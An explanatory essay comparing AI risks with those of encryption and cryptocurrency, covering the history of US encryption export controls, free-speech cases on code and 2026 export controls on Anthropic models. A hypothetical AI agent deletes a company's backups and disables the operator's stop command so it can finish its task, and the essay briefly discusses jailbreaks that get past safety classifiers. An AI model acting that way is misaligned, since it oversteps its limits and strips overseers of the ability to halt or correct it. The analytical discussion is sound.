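# Do the risks of AI differ in kind from those of encryption and cryptocurrency?

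## What the question asks, and the technology behind it

Dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses as well as military, intelligence or criminal ones. Encryption is a standard example in software, since the same program can protect a bank transfer and a smuggler's messages. Cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI) are also dual-use, and governments have tried to control all three. This is difficult because software costs almost nothing to copy and most of its users have done nothing wrong. Those who doubt that AI controls can work often cite the trouble governments had controlling encryption. Others reply that AI poses a different kind of danger, so the older cases prove little about it.

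The dispute became concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic. An export control requires a government licence before an item, software or technical information goes to a foreign country or person. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

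Within days, commentators compared the new controls to the US government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) raised the possibility that the new controls would fail as the old ones had. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that challenged the 1990s controls when they were in force, argued that restricting AI models raises the same free-speech concerns, though it granted that the models "raise new questions".

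### Three readings of "differ in kind"

The claim that AI's risks differ in kind from those of encryption and cryptocurrency can mean at least three things. On a causal reading, AI can cause harm in a way the other technologies cannot. The example usually proposed is a system that does damage nobody asked it to do. On a degree reading, AI causes harm in the same ways, but the difference in amount, such as more victims or a much lower cost to the attacker, is large enough that rules designed for encryption no longer fit. On a legal reading, AI deserves its own legal category, with separate definitions and duties, instead of falling under existing rules on exports, computer crime or negligence.

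Someone can accept one of these readings and reject another. For example, a person may think that AI only helps hackers do what they already do, and still want new rules because it helps so many more of them. That person accepts the degree reading and rejects the causal one. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares the risks by degree, judging the national security risks of spreading encryption "likely smaller in scale" than those under discussion for AI.

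A separate legal category does not require a new kind of harm either. US rules classed encryption products as munitions for about two decades, as Vermeer recounts, although a cipher injures nobody. Similarly, drivers need a different licence for a heavy lorry than for a small car, even though the physics of a collision is the same for both.

One can also accept the causal reading and reject the legal one. Suppose an AI system damages a stranger's computers and no person intended it. That may be a new way for software to cause harm, but a court could perhaps treat the company that ran the system much as it treats a company whose machinery fails, because negligence law has never required malice. The causal reading could also be right and the degree reading wrong, if this new way of causing harm has so far led only to small harms.

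Separating these readings matters because evidence for one is often used to support another. For example, a demonstration that a model exceeded its instructions is relevant to the causal reading, but it does not establish that an export licence is the right legal response.

### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns readable data into a form that looks random to anyone without the right key, which is a long number used to encrypt or decrypt the data. In older systems, the sender and receiver use the same key, so they must first share it secretly, which is awkward for two strangers on an open network. Public-key cryptography, which academic researchers invented in the 1970s, removes this problem by giving each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it.

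RSA, a well-known scheme that carries the initials of its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, works as follows. The user picks two prime numbers *p* and *q* and publishes their product *n*, together with a number *e*. From *p* and *q* the user also computes a secret number *d*, such that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). A sender encrypts the number *m* as

*c* = *m*^*e* mod *n*,

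where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The owner of the private key recovers the message as *m* = *c*^*d* mod *n*. Take *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, which gives *n* = 33, and let *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. The message 4 becomes 64 mod 33, or 31, and 31^7 mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone can split 33 into its factors and so work out *d*. With primes of about 300 digits each, nobody has published a practical way to do it on existing computers.

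The same pair of keys can also produce a digital signature. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and self-custody

Cryptocurrency depends on signatures more than on secrecy. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers hold in matching copies. The transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block includes a hash of the previous block, a short fingerprint computed from that block's contents. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint no longer matches and the other computers reject the altered copy. Bitcoin, the oldest cryptocurrency, does not encrypt this record, so anyone can read it. Holders use a private key to sign transfers of their coins, and the network accepts a transfer only if the signature is valid.

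Many people leave their private key with an exchange, a company that trades and stores coins for its customers. An exchange is an intermediary, meaning a company between the technology and its user that the law can require to do things such as check a customer's identity or freeze an account. Under self-custody, holders keep the key themselves, so no company stands between them and the network, and none can restore a key they lose.

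A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The computers that maintain the blockchain run it whenever someone sends it a transaction, and it can hold coins and pay them out according to its rules. A simple one might hold a buyer's payment until the buyer signs for the goods. Some authors build in a way to pause or change the program. Without one, the contract keeps running as written, and its author can no more stop it than anyone else can.

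### Models, weights and hosted access

An AI model of the kind at issue in 2026 is a very large mathematical function. Text or images go in, and text or some other output comes out. The numbers inside the function, its weights, determine which output follows from which input, and training is the process that sets them. For a language model, the training program starts from random weights, feeds in a passage of text and has the function predict the next word or part of a word. A quantity called the loss, *L*, measures how wrong the prediction was. The program then moves each weight *w* a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

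*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers. They choose the data, the scoring method and the training program, but nobody writes the weights by hand. The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models, and training and running them usually takes data centres full of specialised chips.

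The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file, the code to run it and enough hardware can run the model. AI resembles encryption in that the end product of each is not a physical thing, although both depend on computing hardware. Vermeer lists this similarity between the two technologies first.

Developers make models available in two main ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet. The provider can read those requests, refuse them or close the account. It can also use safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring meant to stop the model from helping with harmful tasks. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show how much safeguards affect a product. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the two share one underlying model, but Fable had stronger protections and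 went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected partners. One of the protections is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the answer when they detect a harmful cybersecurity task.

Safeguards on a hosted model can be bypassed with techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) conceded that probably no provider can make a model perfectly resistant to them at present. The company said it aimed to make each jailbreak either narrow in what it unlocks or very expensive to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring. It required customers' Fable data to be retained for 30 days for this purpose. Such monitoring is possible only because the requests pass through the provider's machines.

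Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The developer does not see the requests of people who run the model on their own machines, and it cannot recall copies. A user with some technical skill can also train the safeguards out of the model.

Hosted access to an AI model does not fit easily with the idea of an export. Tech Policy Press noted after the June order that export rules already covered software and unpublished technical data as well as physical goods. But those rules are based on the assumption that something crosses a border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a company's weights may never leave the United States while customers around the world use the model's capabilities.

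### AI agents

A chatbot produces text, which has no effect until a person acts on it. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. The developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and gives it a goal. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent repairing a faulty program may read dozens of files, edit several, run the tests and, if they fail, try a different fix. The person who set the task has typically approved the goal and perhaps a list of permitted tools, but has not necessarily seen the individual steps.

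### Dual use, and three ways for harm to come about

The term "dual-use" covers two different situations. A cipher has a narrow function that people use for different purposes. General-purpose computers and software can take on any task, so their makers do not fix their use. AI models with general abilities are closer to the second case, but even a single ability can serve opposing purposes. Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the June order as essentially a request that the model read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Defenders make such requests every day, and attackers can also use a list of flaws.

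Vermeer classes nuclear technology, the internet and encryption all as dual-use, but their regulation had little in common, so the label does not settle how a government should treat a technology. Asking how the harm arises is more helpful. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents, which was already common by then. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious intent. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Both terms apply outside AI. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom is misusing encryption, and a programming error that leaks private keys is an accident.

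Loss of control has no equally settled definition. A workable one is that a system keeps acting in ways its operators did not choose and cannot readily stop or correct. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, this would be an accident because nobody intended the behaviour. It is still useful to separate it from other accidents, because most accidents stop getting worse once somebody notices and turns the system off, and that remedy fails under loss of control.

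Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its database. If the agent deletes the backups because a saboteur told it to, that is misuse. If it deletes them on its own to free up space, and the operator then halts it, that is an accident. If it also disables the operator's stop command because stopping would leave the task unfinished, the operator has lost control of it. A smart contract without an administrator can't be stopped either, but it only carries out steps that its author wrote into the code, even if the author didn't foresee their consequences.

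Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, which considers the incentives around a technology as well as the last person or machine in the chain of causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Someone who examined only the car's vision system would have missed most of this. In cases of misuse, too, a criminal's conduct may be only part of the explanation.

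### Six questions for every technology

Vermeer compared his historical technologies on four traits: whether they pose security or safety risks, whether they are dual-use, whether competing in their development is difficult, and whether they involve physical assets that someone can control. Nuclear technology has all four. Encryption poses security risks and is dual-use, but it has neither high barriers to development nor controllable physical assets. That is a helpful start, though the traits do not capture whether harm needs a wrongdoer, or whether anyone can undo it. A comparison of AI with encryption and cryptocurrency needs somewhat finer questions:

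1. What does the technology contribute to a harm, beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information (its marginal risk)?
2. Does the harm need a human wrongdoer?
3. Can the maker specify the technology's behaviour in advance?
4. How large is the worst harm, and how far can anyone reverse it?
5. Is there a control point, meaning a person, company or physical item through which use must pass, so that a rule can take effect there?
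6. Does the technology favour attackers or defenders?

The questions about wrongdoers and about specifying behaviour bear mainly on the causal reading. Marginal risk, the size of the worst harm and the balance between attack and defence bear mainly on the degree reading. The question about control points matters most to the legal reading, because a new legal category needs somebody who can carry out the duties it creates. This question is separate from how dangerous a technology is, since even a very dangerous one may have no point at which a rule could be enforced.

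## US export controls on encryption, 1976 to 2000

Until the 1970s, the US government hardly needed rules to keep strong encryption scarce. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, did most of the serious work in the field and kept the most advanced techniques classified, and the commercial market was small. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress ordered while the export controls were in force, starts from this history.

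University researchers ended the NSA's near-monopoly on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, and the RSA scheme followed about a year later. Neither was classified, so anyone could read how they worked.

Export law gave the government some control over such research, though it was awkward to apply. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for military goods, covered technical information about cryptography as well as equipment. Even a talk at an open conference inside the United States could count as an export, because foreigners might attend. In the late 1970s, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a warning that a planned presentation by Hellman's group might break these rules. Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA, but the National Research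 Council says it came from an NSA employee acting unofficially. Hellman's group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead.

Under a truce that began in 1980, researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency asked for few changes over the next fifteen years, and the Council found no lasting harm to academic work. Vermeer treats this as the period when encryption policy worked best, because each side accepted that the other had a legitimate interest. But a voluntary review that changed so few papers can't have done much to slow the spread of knowledge.

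### What a key length means

Most of the later argument was about key length, measured in bits (binary digits). A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one by one. At a speed of *r* keys per second, trying them all takes

*T* = 2^*k* / *r*.

In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own unclassified data and recommended it to business. DES used 56-bit keys, while IBM's original design had 128-bit keys, and the NSA's part in the revision led many people to suspect sabotage. According to the Council's history, the shorter key clearly weakened the cipher, but some of the NSA's other suggestions strengthened it against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

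In 1998 the EFF built a machine, for less than $250,000, whose only purpose was to search for DES keys. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, the formula gives the following times:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

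On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. With some luck, the EFF machine solved a public DES challenge sooner than that, in 56 hours. Searching all 128-bit keys at the same speed would take almost nine billion times the present age of the universe, so faster hardware of the same kind makes no practical difference.

RSA key lengths aren't directly comparable to those of ordinary ciphers, because factoring *n* is much quicker than trying every key. A 512-bit RSA key is therefore far weaker than a 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher, and researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number in 1999.

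### Strong encryption as a munition

The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. Before 1983 every export needed its own licence, but after that the government made exceptions. Products that only checked identities or detected tampering moved to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, and banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions. In 1992, after an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, mass-market software qualified for the lenient list if it used one of two specified ciphers with a 40-bit key. If the software used public-key methods to exchange keys, the public keys could be no longer than 512 bits.

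The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Keys of that length were soon broken. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez, of the French institute INRIA, recovered a 40-bit key from a test message to Netscape's online shop in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also recovered a 40-bit key, using one $83,000 graphics computer. It tried 830,000 keys a second and could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 2,750 years.

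Senior intelligence officials told the Council that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run whatever they did. The Council identified two purposes behind the controls. They were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, and to let the government watch and influence commercial products, since any company that wanted to sell abroad had to show its design to the authorities first.

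The second purpose helps explain why companies complained as much about the process as about the limits. They could not appeal to a court, and the reasons for a refusal might be classified. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Officials had told it that approval would be a formality, but after more than a year it was still waiting for a licence. The government also claimed control over products with no encryption in them if they had a "socket" where a customer could add it.

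The internet made matters worse, because nobody had settled whether someone in California who put a program on a public server had exported it if someone in Norway downloaded it. The Council found no formal document that answered this, but it did find a 1994 State Department letter that suggested two ways a server could stay within the law. The server could admit only users in the United States and Canada, or it could keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with the current name posted beside a notice that the software was for North American use only.

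Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, faced this uncertainty. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. From its second version, it combined RSA with a cipher that used 128-bit keys, far beyond the export limit. Copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad. In 1993 federal investigators opened a criminal inquiry into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. They closed it in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law. By then people in many countries already had PGP, so the investigation could not have contained it.

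### The Clipper chip

Export controls did not apply inside the United States, where Americans could legally use any encryption they liked. This began to worry the government in 1992, when AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. Earlier encrypted telephones had sold in small numbers, but AT&T could sell to a mass market, and police with a warrant would then be unable to understand the calls they intercepted.

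The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip. It offered strong encryption, with an 80-bit key and a classified cipher called Skipjack, but it used key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of the key for the authorities. It worked as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a permanent unit key and split it into two parts. Two government agencies each kept one part, so that neither could use it alone.
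2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a 128-bit block of data called the law enforcement access field. This held the chip's serial number, the session key (encrypted with the unit key) and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a key common to all Clipper chips.
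4. Police with a warrant would record the call, use the common key to read the serial number, and obtain both parts of the unit key from the agencies. With the unit key they could recover the session key and listen to the call.

The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid field. But it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's 16-bit checksum, not whether the field really contained the session key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random fields and test each one on their own chip until one passed. The other party's chip would accept this false field, and the police would find nothing useful in it. On the prototype he tested, the search took about 40 minutes on average, which is too slow for a phone call but practical for stored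 files or email.

Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper probably would have failed even without it. The National Research Council records that almost all the written comments the government invited on the standard opposed it, but the government adopted it anyway in February 1994. Buyers had to trust a cipher they couldn't inspect, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held. The standard was also voluntary, so a criminal who knew about it could choose another product, or encrypt a message with PGP before a Clipper device handled it. To catch such people, the government would have had to ban the alternatives, which it never did.

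### The National Research Council's verdict

The National Research Council published its study in May 1996. Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) summed up the advice as weaker controls on encryption and stronger measures against its criminal use, including laws to penalise that use. The Council wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". It recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export at once. It also recommended that companies on an approved list get stronger products quickly if they agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to a lawful request. Tech Monitor reported that the committee also advised against aggressively promoting key escrow straight away.

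The National Research Council's evidence on whether the controls had worked partly supported each side. Supporters were right that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. US firms accounted for over half of world sales of information technology, and very few foreign companies offered the ordinary word processors, browsers or databases with built-in encryption that most customers wanted. Commerce Department and NSA researchers had looked for general-purpose foreign software with encryption and found none.

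Critics of the controls relied on a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems that counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The Council accepted that there were capable foreign suppliers and that hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download encryption software. It was less impressed by the products. The brochures and manuals it examined included those of a British product that allowed one-character keys and an Israeli one that allowed a key with no characters. The Council did not think American stand-alone products were better on average. Stand-alone programs were also less convenient than built-in encryption, so fewer people used them.

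The controls had little effect on the most important targets of US intelligence. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the Council stated that some foreign targets already used encryption that was, for practical purposes, unbreakable. The controls worked best on people who would use encryption if it came with their software but would not go looking for it. This still helped intelligence agencies, because many people of interest are careless. It was uncertain, however, how much the controls reduced the use of encryption abroad, since most Americans did not use it either, though no law stopped them.

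### From the Munitions List to general release

In late 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, which placed it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for dual-use exports. The move partly relaxed the controls, but the order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), withheld one of the main benefits that exporters might have expected. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. The order made this optional for encryption and declared that the facts about foreign availability could not go before a court without exposing secrets. It also controlled software because of what it could do, not because of any information it conveyed. This distinction became important in the lawsuits that Daniel Bernstein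 and Peter Junger brought over the publication of code.

The new rules used export licences to revive key escrow under the name of key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce agency in charge of the EAR, set out the terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996). A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it submitted a plan to develop or market products that let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The Bureau would check its progress every six months. The government thus adopted the Council's figure of 56 bits but attached the kind of condition the Council had warned against. The GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, noted that the Bureau estimated the industry's paperwork costs at $591,850 but did not estimate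 the cost of developing the recovery products.

This bargain lasted for about its full two-year term. In July 1998 the EFF's machine showed that a private group with a modest budget could break 56-bit DES. That September the Bureau allowed exports of products with keys of any length to banks in specified countries. At the end of the year, under a rule in the Federal Register (1998), it dropped the requirement for key-recovery plans. It also allowed exports of products with keys of any length to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to insurers, health providers and online merchants in approved countries. The merchants could use the software to take orders and payments but not to let customers write to one another.

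In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* let companies export encryption of any strength to any non-government customer after a technical review. They could normally ship 30 days after filing a complete request, even if the review had not finished. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could export freely available source code, the human-readable form of a program, without a review if they emailed the Bureau a copy or the web address. The rule also let US companies share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review. This is called a deemed export, because the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's country. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, by contrast, expressly covered foreign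 employees.

The permitted lengths for ordinary commercial products changed as follows:

| Date | Longest key without an individual licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software with one of two named ciphers |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | Technical review and an approved key-recovery plan; 40 bits without a plan |
| December 1998 | 56 bits, or any length for favoured sectors | Technical review; no exports to seven embargoed countries |
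| January 2000 | Any length | Technical review for most products; licences for non-retail sales to governments; the same seven countries excluded |

The key lengths allowed for export consistently lagged behind what attackers could break. Companies were still shipping 40-bit software after students had broken it, and 56-bit products became freely exportable only after the EFF had shown how to break them.

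### What the controls achieved

Vermeer concludes that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though motivated users obtained it anyway. His evidence on both points comes from the Council's study, so the two reports are not independent findings. The controls failed if they were meant to keep strong encryption from hostile governments and determined criminals, but they had some success for perhaps a decade if they were meant to delay routine use by everyone else, which is closer to what intelligence officials told the Council. Nobody outside the agencies can say what intelligence that delay produced.

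The cost to industry is harder to establish than most accounts suggest. Vermeer finds some evidence that US firms lost market share to foreign competitors. The Council documented sales that US firms couldn't make, but it also found that foreign vendors had "yet to fill the void", so in 1996 the loss to competitors was mostly a forecast. The Council's lowest estimate of the affected market was several hundred million dollars a year, and its highest covered every product that might one day include encryption.

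There is better evidence that the controls weakened security in the United States. Selling two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold the exportable one to everybody. The controls therefore in effect restricted encryption at home, though Congress had never passed such a restriction. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops, but far more people used the version on its website, which had to meet the export limit. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often did not. The FBI itself told the Council that export controls may have slowed the sale of encryption products in the United States.

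Weak encryption did not stop people from shopping online. Daniel Bernstein's blog post *The sins of the 90s* (cr.yp.to, 2024) estimates that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s relied on 512-bit RSA. Amazon's revenue still grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999. Bernstein fought the controls in court and believes they contributed to attacks, but he rejects the claim that online commerce needed their repeal. He points out that attackers in those years had plenty of easier ways into a computer than breaking its encryption.

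### Export-grade weaknesses after 2000

Some of the damage appeared long after the rules had changed. To serve both domestic and foreign customers, designers had built a weak "export-grade" option into the protocols that protect web traffic. Many servers kept supporting it for years, mostly because nobody had removed it.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the site offered a 512-bit export-grade RSA key. Because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted the weak key although they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key with roughly $100 of rented computing time and read the traffic. Logjam, disclosed two months later, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another public-key method for agreeing on a secret key. Logjam exploited a flaw in the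 protocol for setting up the connection, so it did not depend on a browser error.

Vermeer adds a case from 2023 involving TETRA, a radio standard used by police and emergency services in many countries. One of its ciphers, intended for wider export, nominally had an 80-bit key, but researchers found that its design reduced the effective key length to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can search in minutes or less. TETRA is a European standard, so American rules were not solely responsible. The case shows that designers outside the United States made the same kind of compromise, and that users could rely on a weakened cipher for decades without knowing it was weak.

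These security failures occurred without any wrongdoing at the design stage. Regulators had assumed that weak products would expose foreign targets and leave Americans safe, but Americans ended up using software made for export too, and anyone who knew about the weakness could exploit it.

### Whether the fears came true

The controls reflected a fear that spies, terrorists and criminals would "go dark", meaning that the authorities could intercept their messages but not read them. In his order and the accompanying memorandum, Clinton wrote of harm to national security and of international criminal organisations that might threaten Americans' safety.

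Encryption did deprive intelligence agencies of information. In a 2010 presentation leaked by Edward Snowden and quoted on the cr.yp.to blog, GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, described vast amounts of encrypted internet data that the agencies had until then thrown away. But GCHQ also reported that the NSA had spent a decade working to break common forms of internet encryption, and that much of this data was now usable. Vermeer cites another method, attempts to insert secret weaknesses into encryption standards, as a reason for the lasting distrust between the NSA and the industry.

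Early evidence suggests that encryption hindered criminal investigations less than officials had predicted. US courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, but their report for 2012 was the first to record cases in which encryption had prevented investigators from reading what they intercepted, and it recorded only four. These figures would miss any case in which police didn't seek a wiretap because they knew they couldn't read the service's messages.

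Locked phones later became a bigger obstacle for investigators. The FBI said that it had been unable to open about 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year, then acknowledged in May 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. Press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower figure represents a lot of investigations, though police may find the evidence they need elsewhere. I know of no public count of crimes that went unsolved because of encryption, so the fear that it would keep police from solving crimes remains partly untested.

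### What remains of the controls

Encryption never left the EAR, although Vermeer's timeline marks the "end of export controls" around 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, extended mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits. Most commercial encryption can now be exported without an individual licence, though exporters of some products must still submit them for classification or file annual reports. Certain sales to foreign governments and most exports to embargoed countries need a licence. Since 2021, publishers of freely available source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Separate entries in the EAR cover some hacking tools.

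The main disputes have moved from exports to access, and from software developers to the companies that store people's data. In early 2025, the press revealed that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that customers protect with optional encryption for which Apple holds no key. Apple withdrew the option in Britain rather than build a way in. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October newspapers reported a second order, this time limited to British users' data.

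## Is publishing code, or model weights, protected speech?

In the 1990s, three Americans who wanted to share encryption programs sued the US government over its export controls. They argued that source code is a form of writing, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from requiring a licence to publish it. One of the three men lost, one won a ruling that the court later withdrew, and one won a ruling that the First Amendment protects source code, though the court did not decide how much. Opponents of controls on AI models often cite these cases as proof that "code is speech", which overstates what the courts decided.

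US courts usually decide first whether an activity counts as speech, and then how strong a reason the government needs to restrict it. A rule that targets the ideas people express must pass strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. If the rule has another purpose and limits speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which means the rule must serve an important government interest and not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. A programmer can therefore persuade a court that code is speech and still lose. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that force people to get permission before they speak.

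### The encryption cases

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department said they did not. Karn then asked about a disk holding the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

Karn sued, and in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code, and applied the intermediate scrutiny test from a 1968 Supreme Court case about draft-card burning. He found that the government's aim of stopping foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages had nothing to do with the ideas in the code. Karn argued that people abroad could already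 get the code from the book or the internet. Richey would not consider whether that made the control pointless, because he saw that as a foreign-policy judgment for the President. He also thought it reasonable to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. In 1997, after the controls had moved to the Commerce Department, an appeals court sent the case back without settling the speech claim.

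Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fingerprint that nobody can reverse. He wrote a program called Snuffle that turned such a function into a cipher, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. Officials told him he needed a licence to export the source code, a paper about it and instructions in English. They dropped their claim over the paper after he sued.

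In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to one another, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could hardly give officials unlimited power to license speech.

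Fletcher's main objection was to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could not go to court. She concluded that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

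She also stressed that the ruling was narrow. Much software, she wrote, is surely not expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the binary form that a computer runs. The version of Snuffle that Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything, because he had left out the hash function. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the second vote for Bernstein, saw merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

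In September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing decision, and the case ended in 2003 without one. Lawyers can still cite Bernstein's earlier victories in the trial court, but other courts do not have to follow them.

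Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but that its licence rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. The trial court ruled against him because it thought the code's function overshadowed anything the code expressed.

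The Sixth Circuit, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), reversed that decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that the code's function becomes relevant when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but could not tell from the evidence whether it should in this case. They told the trial court to reconsider Junger's claims under the government's new export rules, starting with whether he could still challenge them as a whole.

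*Junger* is therefore the best appellate authority for people who want to publish source code, though it binds only the federal courts in Ohio and three other states. It also left open how dangerous a program must be before the government may restrict it, which is the question that matters most to a regulator.

### Rules aimed at what code does

A lawsuit over DVD copying answered part of that question. DeCSS was a program that removed the encryption from DVDs so that people could copy the films. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on the magazine's website. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that prohibits people from distributing tools that break copy protection. After a trial, the court ordered him to stop posting DeCSS or linking to it.

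The Second Circuit, which covers New York and two other states, upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that computer code can qualify for First Amendment protection. But the law applied to DeCSS because the program unlocked films, regardless of what it might also teach a reader about encryption. The court treated the ban as a content-neutral rule and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny.

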